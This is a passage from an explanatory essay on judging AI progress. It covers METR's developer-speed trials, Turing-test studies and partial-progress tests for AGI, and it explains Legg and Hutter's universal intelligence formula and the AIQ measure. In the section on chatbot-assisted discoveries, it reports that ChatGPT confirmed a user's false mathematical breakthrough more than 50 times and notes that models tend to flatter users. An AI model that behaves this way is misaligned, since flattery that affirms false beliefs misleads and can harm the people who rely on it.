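The 95% interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unfavourable to AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and the developers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

Later models seemed to change the result. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

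METR considers these data unreliable and likely to understate the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly for $50 an hour, so some of the keenest users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to record the time spent on any single task. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is out of date as a claim about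 current ones.

People may well still overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, even if it no longer slows them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked about both speed and value because the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

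Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was far from random, with a response rate of about 2% among people contacted by email, so the medians are weak evidence about programmers in general. Evidence from finished products also suggests that people overstate the gains. In research reported by MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software.

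A single programmer can run a crude version of the trial by listing jobs in advance, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI on each, and keeping a log. This only works if the programmer is willing to do some of the jobs without AI, and the second trial shows that such people are getting harder to find.

### Discoveries made with a chatbot

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He had no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* recounts that he developed the idea with ChatGPT over 21 days and 300 hours of conversation. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it told him the discovery was real. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, claiming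 that its product caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation (Milton 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

Brooks did try to check, but the more than 50 answers he got came from one conversation, so they were not independent opinions. A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, which by then included weeks of excitement about the formula. Google's Gemini finally changed his mind. An account excerpted by Longreads attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole scenario in its first message rather than building it up piece by piece. That seems plausible, though one case cannot separate the effect of a fresh start from that of a different model.

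Brooks was not alone. The essay *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* addresses a growing number of people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a large language model (LLM). Many more people have been fooled, it warns, than have made real breakthroughs. It recommends three checks:

1. **Ask a fresh model.** The user takes the claim to a leading model that has not seen the earlier conversation, and decides beforehand how to respond to a negative answer. Without that commitment, it is very easy to dismiss an unwelcome reply.
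2. **State a prediction.** The user writes down a specific, measurable result that the theory predicts and other theories do not, registers it publicly, and then runs the experiment.
3. **Ask an outside expert.** Someone who works in the field can say whether the idea is new and whether it even makes sense. Some of these theories add together quantities in different units, a mistake that a physics student would notice.

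Some readers have objected that the second check is too strict, since plenty of good science consists of observing things or explaining known results. This is true, but the author replied that readers who have been fooled would assume the exception applied to them. The first check also has a weakness, because models tend to flatter users and may call an idea novel when asked directly. Searching for earlier work on the idea is probably more informative than asking a model whether it is new.

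The same checks apply to the belief that one's conversations have turned a chatbot into AGI. Anyone who believes this could name a kind of problem that the ordinary chatbot fails and the transformed one should solve, have someone else write 20 new examples, and test both chatbots on them. If the two score about the same, the conversations have changed how the chatbot talks without changing what it can do.

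Experts can also be too impressed by an AI result at first. An OpenAI paper answered a long-standing question in algebra by showing that at least one group cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler groups. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result stunned him until he read it as he would have read a human's paper. He and colleagues then found that it combined existing ideas and was less novel than it first appeared.

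Dismissing a result because a chatbot helped produce it would also be a mistake. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI to prove in a day what would once have taken them weeks or months, and reports that some of the results are as good as work in professional journals. Those mathematicians can usually recognise a bad proof, whereas Brooks had to rely on ChatGPT to check its own work.

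### How sceptics deceive themselves

Sceptics can make a version of the mistake McDermott described, in which a researcher treats a known fault as already fixed. They may assume that nobody will ever fix it. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, and in 1967 MIT's Mac Hack program beat him. He protested, fairly, that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said they couldn't improve, but many people had read his description as a prediction.

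When a machine overcomes a supposed limit, people often decide that the task never required intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now known as the AI effect, in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. In the same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter also guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. But after Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

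I think Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess, though believers often call this moving the goalposts. He had claimed that only a generally intelligent program could master chess, and Deep Blue, which could do nothing else, refuted that. His revision would have been suspect if Deep Blue had also written good essays and he had still said that chess showed nothing. Critics who raise a criterion after a system meets it should therefore be able to say what the system still cannot do, in terms that someone could test, which rules out a lack of "real" understanding or Goertzel's missing "creative spark".

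A sceptic's description can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" creates an illusion of flexible learning by grouping together separate systems built for folding proteins, playing chess, translating and answering questions. That was a strong point about the AI of 2015, and it still is about protein folding. But the chatbots she criticises in the same article use one model to translate, answer questions and write programs, so their flexibility across those tasks is real.

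Sceptical forecasts are easier to check when they include numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and in 2025 it compared some of their forecasts with what had happened. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 2.3% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. For the scores that AI reached on three other benchmarks, the superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the specialists 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

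Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures (0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201) and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. The mistake does not seem to come from general pessimism about technology, because the same forecasters expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

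The experts in METR's first trial predicted that AI would cut developers' time by nearly 40%, but their time rose by 19%. The experts who forecast test scores had guessed too low, which suggests that expert opinion can be too cautious about test scores and too hopeful about AI's effect on people's work.

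## Which tests ask a machine to pass as human or do human tasks?

ELIZA's users judged it by how the conversation felt to them. The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, also depends on what people believe after a conversation, but the machine competes against a human and is scored by how often the judges are wrong. Later tests require a machine to do other things people do, such as earn a degree or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

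### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game whose result people could observe. He argued that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them, and if the woman writes that she is the woman, the man can write the same. A computer then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the computer as with the man. The error rate with the man serves as a human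 baseline, but most later versions have dropped it and use a computer and a person who both claim to be human.

Typing hid the machine's appearance but still let the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, then takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100. A machine that added instantly and correctly might give itself away. Turing conceded that the game could be unfair to machines, since a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose, so failing is weak evidence that a machine can't think. He replied only that this unfairness wouldn't matter if a machine could win anyway.

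Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that this was a forecast and that Turing set no strict threshold. Many people have nevertheless read it as a pass mark, under which a machine must fool 30% of its judges.

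### From the Loebner Prize to GPT-4.5

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, had human judges evaluate chatbots. The first winner succeeded partly by imitating human typing errors. Each year the most human-seeming program won a small prize, but none won the grand prize for robustly passing as human, and the contest ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

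In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 10 of 30 judges (33%) in five-minute conversations that it was human. Its programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and its grammar. The result counts as a pass only if Turing's forecast is treated as a pass mark. Thirty judges were also too few to measure the chatbot's underlying success rate precisely, which by the standard calculation could be anywhere from 19% to 51%.

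Large language models did better at passing as human. In 2023 an online game called "Human or Not?" paired each player with one unseen partner. Players took bots for people about 40% of the time and recognised human partners 73% of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that GPT-4 was taken for a person 54% of the time. In a two-player game, however, a trusting judge can call everyone human. A three-player game avoids this because the judge has to choose between the machine and a person.

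Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran a three-player version of the Turing test. They released their first results in 2025 and published them in a journal in 2026, along with a replication. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online survey platform, and randomly assigned them to be judges or human respondents. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. The researchers told some models only that they were taking a Turing test. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang. The replication used 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations.

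| System | Instructions | Judges chose it as the human (5 minutes) | Judges chose it as the human (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no persona | 21% | not tested |

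If judges can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona significantly more often than the real people it was compared with. The replication suggests that the five-minute limit alone doesn't explain these models' success. Turing's forecast was therefore about 25 years too early. His storage estimate was also far too low, since the LLaMa model's 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 6,500 times the capacity he had in mind.

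These results don't hold under all conditions. Other researchers complained that no such study had followed Turing's instructions, and ran a three-player game with no time limit and with a man imitating a woman as the benchmark. All but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Systems that talk aloud are also much easier to detect. In the tests reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges rated human speakers as human 86.7% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, compared with 37.8% and 36.6% for the best systems. Turing excluded voices from his game, so these results don't count against a pass in it, but they limit what a pass shows about imitating people in general.

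### Why passing persuaded few researchers

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that success in the game could never prove understanding, because a program could follow rules to produce the right symbols without knowing what the symbols meant. Jones and Bergen's results give a more practical reason to doubt that the test mainly measures intelligence. GPT-4o could write computer programs and translate between languages, yet judges chose it as the human no more often than ELIZA. They chose GPT-4.5 twice as often when it was given a persona, although the instructions taught it no new mathematics or science.

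Most judges made small talk about daily life and opinions. They tended to believe that a respondent was human if it made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something or avoided sounding formal. Bergen doubts that Turing had such traits in mind, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* he says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The models needed a person to tell them how to seem human. Developers can aim for humanlike traits directly. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* concludes that a pass shows only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, at which human judges do badly.

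Results also depend on who the judges are. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about life on their own campus. Researchers in Finland expected their language and culture to make imitation harder still, but the model they tested met the pass mark they had registered in advance, as *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The researchers subtract wrong verdicts from right ones and divide by the number of games:

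(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

Guessing would produce a score of zero, but with so few games, judges with real skill could also have scored zero. Leaving out the undecided games, the result is compatible with judges who are right anywhere from 35% to 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen's proposed pass mark has a similar weakness, because a machine passes if judges choose it at a rate not significantly below 50%. A machine chosen in 2 of 10 games would pass at the usual 5% level, while one chosen in 20 of 100 would clearly fail. A test with this kind of pass mark needs a minimum number of games, because a machine can pass more easily when there are fewer of them.

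The imitation game still has an advantage over a fixed list of questions, because a judge can follow up on a strange answer and developers can't prepare for the exact conversation beforehand. The test would be much harder with expert judges who had hours to spend and money at stake, and some forecasting questions about AGI specify a long, adversarial version. Passing even the five-minute version refutes the claim that no machine could pass as human in casual typed conversation, but it doesn't establish much about what else the machine can do.

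### The Lovelace Test and Winograd schemas

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001 as a test of creativity. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. The machine has to produce something, such as a story, by a process it can repeat, so a lucky hardware fault doesn't count. It passes if its designers can't explain how it produced the result, even with full knowledge of its design and time to study it.

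This pass mark made more sense for programs that people wrote line by line. A language model's developers usually can't trace a particular sentence back through billions of numbers, so even a dull poem might pass. But if a general account of how the model learned from text counts as an explanation, perhaps nothing it writes can pass. The AGI Society's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests lists "Prior GPT evidence" here instead of a result for Astra. In 2014 Mark Riedl proposed a revision that avoids the problem of what counts as an explanation. A judge asks for a story or picture that meets certain conditions, then adds conditions until the machine fails. Chatbots can now satisfy quite elaborate requests of this kind, but the score still depends on the judge.

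Hector Levesque proposed another replacement for the Turing test in 2011, with no conversation and no need to deceive anyone. It uses pairs of sentences modelled on an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

The machine has to identify who "they" refers to. Changing one word reverses the answer, so grammar alone doesn't help, and Levesque expected a machine to need common sense about councils and protests. Guessing scores 50%, and people are nearly always right. A contest in 2016 offered $25,000 to a program that reached 90%, but the best entry scored 58% in the first round. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences had passed 90% on the standard collection. Researchers who had helped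 develop the test later co-wrote a history declaring it defeated.

Few people concluded that the models with high scores on Winograd sentences had the common sense of an adult. The sentences were meant to be impossible to solve without common sense, but it now seems that they can be. Many of them were also online for years, so models may have seen them in training, which is another reason to be cautious about high scores. A Winograd test today would need new sentences, and it would still measure only one narrow skill.

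### Tests that need a body

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, doubted that any robot would ever manage to make coffee in a home it had never seen before. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned his remark into a procedure:

1. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots.
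2. It knocks or rings, explains itself and waits for an invitation to come in.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room, without colliding with people, walls, furniture or pets.

Adams and colleagues consider the test very hard to cheat. A robot's makers could give it a database of every coffee machine ever sold, but they couldn't prepare its movements for every kitchen. They also estimate that a 10-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week's practice. But they don't say how many homes the robot should visit, and success in one would only be a demonstration. If the robot succeeded in 20 out of 20 randomly chosen homes, the standard calculation would put its underlying success rate above about 84%.

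In January 2024 the robotics company Figure released a film of a robot making coffee with a capsule machine. The robot had trained on about ten hours of video of people doing the same task. This fell far short of the coffee test because the robot didn't have to find an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar home. Nobody appears to have published a successful attempt under the full rules.

Goertzel's robot student test has a simpler pass mark, which is a university degree. The robot enrols, and its teachers judge it exactly as they would a human student. Language models already do well in many written exams, but a student also has to get to classes, work with other people and keep learning for years. No robot is known to have graduated on these terms. An online university would remove most of the need for a body, and Goertzel suggested tests based on online schools as early as 2008.

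Bringsjord and John Licato proposed the Piaget-MacGyver Room in 2012. They named it after Jean Piaget, who studied how children's reasoning develops, and MacGyver, a television hero who improvises tools from whatever is at hand. The machine's engineers learn in advance what objects the room contains but not what the test will be, which makes it hard to build a program for one known task. To pass, the machine must succeed at any test someone could construct from those objects. No finite number of trials can fully establish this, so testers would have to sample from the possible tests. No system has an accepted pass on this test either.

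The coffee test requires a body, as do the original versions of the robot student test and the room, so none of them can score a language model on its own. If a model controlled a robot and failed to make coffee, the robot's hands might be at fault. A test in a simulated room could separate the model's errors from the robot's, but it would leave out much of what makes the physical task difficult.

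### Goertzel's objection to partial tests

All these tests are meant to identify a finished AGI, or something close to it. Someone building an AGI would also like to know whether it is a quarter or half finished, but Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) argue in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that there may be no good test for this, even in principle.

Goertzel and Wigmore start from the hypothesis, which they call cognitive synergy, that human-level intelligence depends on several parts helping one another. Suppose an AGI needs ten components, such as different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. It would match a person with all ten, be badly impaired with eight, and hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They use ten only as an illustration and don't think anyone knows the real list.

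They then add a stronger assumption, that for any given task someone can build a simple program that does better than six of the ten components working together. They find this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they had found with OpenCog, their own AGI project. If both assumptions hold, a narrow program will beat a half-built AGI on any partial test, so a project's score wouldn't show whether it was on the right path.

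Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have proved nothing and say they would celebrate if someone found a good measure. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) restates the idea mathematically, partly in the hope of measuring how much synergy an AGI design has. Goertzel's later survey still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic", though he thought that recognising a finished AGI might be relatively straightforward.

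They write that two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people with brain injuries often lose some abilities and keep others. A reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment replied that tests can reliably detect a problem with planning, even when they can't show which underlying process is damaged. His profession depends on people with brain damage usually keeping some measurable abilities.

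Language models are also evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Another reader asked whether progress in compressing text could measure progress towards AGI. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing methods, that dramatic gains were extremely hard, and that intermediate progress might not be feasible. A program that predicts the next word well needs less space to record the actual word, so better prediction allows better compression. Since then, language models have become steadily better at prediction, and the intermediate ones could already do many different tasks. If Goertzel answered that language models aren't on the path to AGI, his objection would cover only designs like his own, and he would need other evidence that those designs are on the path.

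### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel, proposed a way to grade partial progress. It can serve as a response to the objection, though it came out of a workshop in October 2009, before Goertzel and Wigmore wrote their post. The roadmap places several scenarios along the course of human development from infancy to adulthood:

- **Video games.** The system learns games that its developers haven't seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. Testers record its scores and how long it takes to learn.
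- **Preschool.** A robot or a simulated child builds with blocks, plays with balls and talks with a teacher.
- **Reading and stories.** The system works through the school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the same assessments as children. In a related scenario, it watches a film and retells the story in words, or turns a story into a film.
- **School.** The system joins a real high school class through a screen. Testers look at its academic progress, how it gets on with the other students and whether its presence affects their learning.
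- **Coffee.** The robot takes the Wozniak test, which Adams and colleagues treat as a special case of Nilsson's proposal to test machines on paid jobs.

For each scenario, researchers would write a few dozen tasks covering 14 areas of ability, including memory, planning, emotion and social interaction. In one preschool task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. A system that did well in a quarter of the areas, across several scenarios, could reasonably be said to show interesting progress. Doing well in half would show very substantial progress, and doing well in 90% would mean the system was close to artificial general intelligence.

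The roadmap deals with part of the objection. A different simple program may beat a half-built AGI at each task, but one simple program need not beat it at all of them. But a developer could join dozens of specialised programs together, with a switch that picks the right one for each task. Adams and colleagues recognise this risk, and recommend broad families of tasks in settings that the developers don't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. A collection of specialised programs would have nothing prepared for a new kind of task. Goertzel also complained that the ranking of systems in compound tests depends on how much weight each task gets. That is true, but reporting the areas separately avoids having to choose weights. Burnell and colleagues now propose to do this, with human samples for comparison.

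The roadmap doesn't help a project whose system would do almost nothing until most of its parts were in place. Such a system might score near zero in all 14 areas for years and then improve suddenly. Adams and colleagues concede that their scenarios don't measure progress precisely, and the percentages they suggest are informative only if abilities develop at least somewhat gradually.

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, suggested looking at how a system acquired its skills. He would take a coffee-making robot seriously only if it had learned simpler skills first. Goertzel replied that someone could program the finished skill in advance and have the robot reveal it in stages. An outside tester could make this deception much harder by choosing new skills and watching the robot learn them.

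A project can also test for synergy directly, without waiting for the finished system. Let f be the system's score on a fixed set of tasks, with component A, component B, both or neither. The extra gain from having them together is

I = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

Suppose the system scores 2% with neither component, 3% with only a new memory, 4% with only a new planner and 20% with both. Adding the separate gains of 1 and 2 points would give 5%, so the other 15 points come from the combination. This result would support the synergy hypothesis even if a narrow program scored 60% on the same tasks. If this extra gain stays near zero for pair after pair, there is less reason to expect a sudden improvement, though larger combinations might still produce one.

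A project's claims can therefore still be checked despite Goertzel and Wigmore's objection, provided that its builders say in advance which combinations of components should help and by how much. Without such predictions, the objection can be used to excuse a low score whether the project is hopeless or promising. If both kinds of project would score near zero with six components, such a score gives a funder no evidence about which kind this one is. The objection also stops applying once the builders say that all the components are in place, because the system should then be able to make the coffee.

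## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula and measured?

The coffee test, the degree and the roadmap all start from things people do, so their designers had to decide which human activities matter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by starting from a definition. They surveyed dozens of existing definitions and proposed their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a formula that, in principle, gives any agent a single score.

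### The formula

An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any problem can be put in this form.

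They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- **μ** is one environment, such as the coin game.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
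- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, known as the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, but the mathematics doesn't require the particular weights Legg and Hutter chose. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging performance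 across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect of the weights. Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons, and the third is chess. Compare a specialist that plays perfect chess but fails at both button games with a generalist that is mediocre at the button games and poor at chess.

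| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternate buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The generalist scores 0.5/8 + 0.3/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.072, over 70 times as much. A plain average of the rewards would put the specialist slightly ahead, at 0.33 to 0.30. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation.

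The agent at the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding a short program that describes an environment only gives an upper limit on K. Showing that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing an answer. No general method can identify all the programs that never stop, a result known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists the resulting incomputability as a major limitation of the definition. A tester also can't try infinitely many environments.

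Legg and Hutter accept this because they were defining intelligence rather than building a test. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to have a strong definition and admit that every test only approximates it. That seems reasonable, but any actual score then comes from a substitute for the formula, and the substitute needs its own evidence.

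One substitute for K is a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which also counts the time t that a program takes to run:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ t)

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. This makes the search finite, because once a tester has found a program with a total of 20, any better one must be shorter than 20 bits and finish in under 2²⁰ steps. The tester can rule out any program that reaches either limit.

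### The C-test and a program that passed IQ tests

José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. It asks for the next letter in a series, like part of an IQ test. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the series interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. The test only includes series for which no other pattern of similar complexity fits, so each has one clearly best answer. This restriction also makes the results less dependent on the choice of reference machine.

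People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test, according to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010). The researchers planned to give the C-test to machines as well, but an experiment with ordinary IQ tests made them doubt that the C-test would measure general intelligence in a machine.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of about 960 lines that used keywords to identify each question's type and then applied a rule for that type. For example, it checked number series for a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. It searched a word list to find letters that would complete both of two partial words. The program averaged 96 on 12 tests, where the average person supposedly scores about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by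 the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59, 60 and 84 on three others. It did worst on questions that relied on general knowledge and language.

The program's average of 96 depended on considerable help from Sanghi and Dowe. They rewrote most of the questions in a form it could read. For multiple-choice questions they couldn't put to it, they gave it 1/n of a mark, where n was the number of options, which is the expected result of guessing. The program couldn't yet handle pictures, number matrices or odd-one-out questions, and a small change in wording could make it fail.

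Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to borrow human tests. People who are good at number series are usually good at many other things, so a few dozen questions can be informative about a person. This did not hold for the program, which could do almost nothing except answer its few kinds of question. Its scores were accurate, but they had very little construct validity as measures of general intelligence. The C-test has the same weakness, because a programmer could write rules for letter series too. Giving each question a mathematically defined difficulty doesn't prevent this.

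In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have experts devise a unique battery of intelligence tests for a computer, but doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that Sanghi and Dowe's program had already done quite well on published tests in 2003. This only partly answers Detterman, because the program's makers had studied the types of questions in those tests, and he was proposing new ones. New questions would have been much harder for the program, but even a high score on them wouldn't show that a machine had the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

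### Tests that let the agent act

The C-test also doesn't measure exploration or planning, because the subject only predicts what comes next and can't affect it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore proposed an "anytime" test, in which a subject acts in a series of environments and receives rewards. Rewards let testers assess subjects that can't follow instructions. In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. The test adapts its difficulty to the subject and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does. The tester can stop at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

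Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried related tests in 2011, using small environments with three, six or nine states. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) suspect this was because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms on universal intelligence. If people wouldn't, a machine could match the human score without being able to do most of what people do, so the score would be little use for checking a claim of AGI.

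Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They didn't try to calculate any environment's complexity. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the sampling does the weighting. The score is then a simple average over N programs:

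AIQ = (1/N) × (reward in program 1 + … + reward in program N)

Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward flipped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They gave programs 1,000 computing steps to respond to each action and discarded those that took longer. This dealt with the halting problem but excluded about 10% of programs.

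They tested six agents, which finished in this order, from lowest to highest, when each had 100,000 turns per environment:

1. Random acts at random.
2. Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0) is the simplest form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ) is a more general form of the same algorithm.
5. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

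Legg and Veness had expected this order. With fewer turns, all the learning agents scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the others kept their order. The results also changed little when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, swapped the order of rewards and observations, or allowed more computing time. MC-AIXI scored higher when it ran more simulations before each action, as a better planner should.

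These results show that AIQ can rank simple learning programs sensibly, which an IQ test could not do. They are weaker evidence that AIQ measures general intelligence, because the researchers judged the results against their own expectations and the agents were all fairly similar learners. AIQ also has no human baseline, since no people took the test.

### The choice of reference machine

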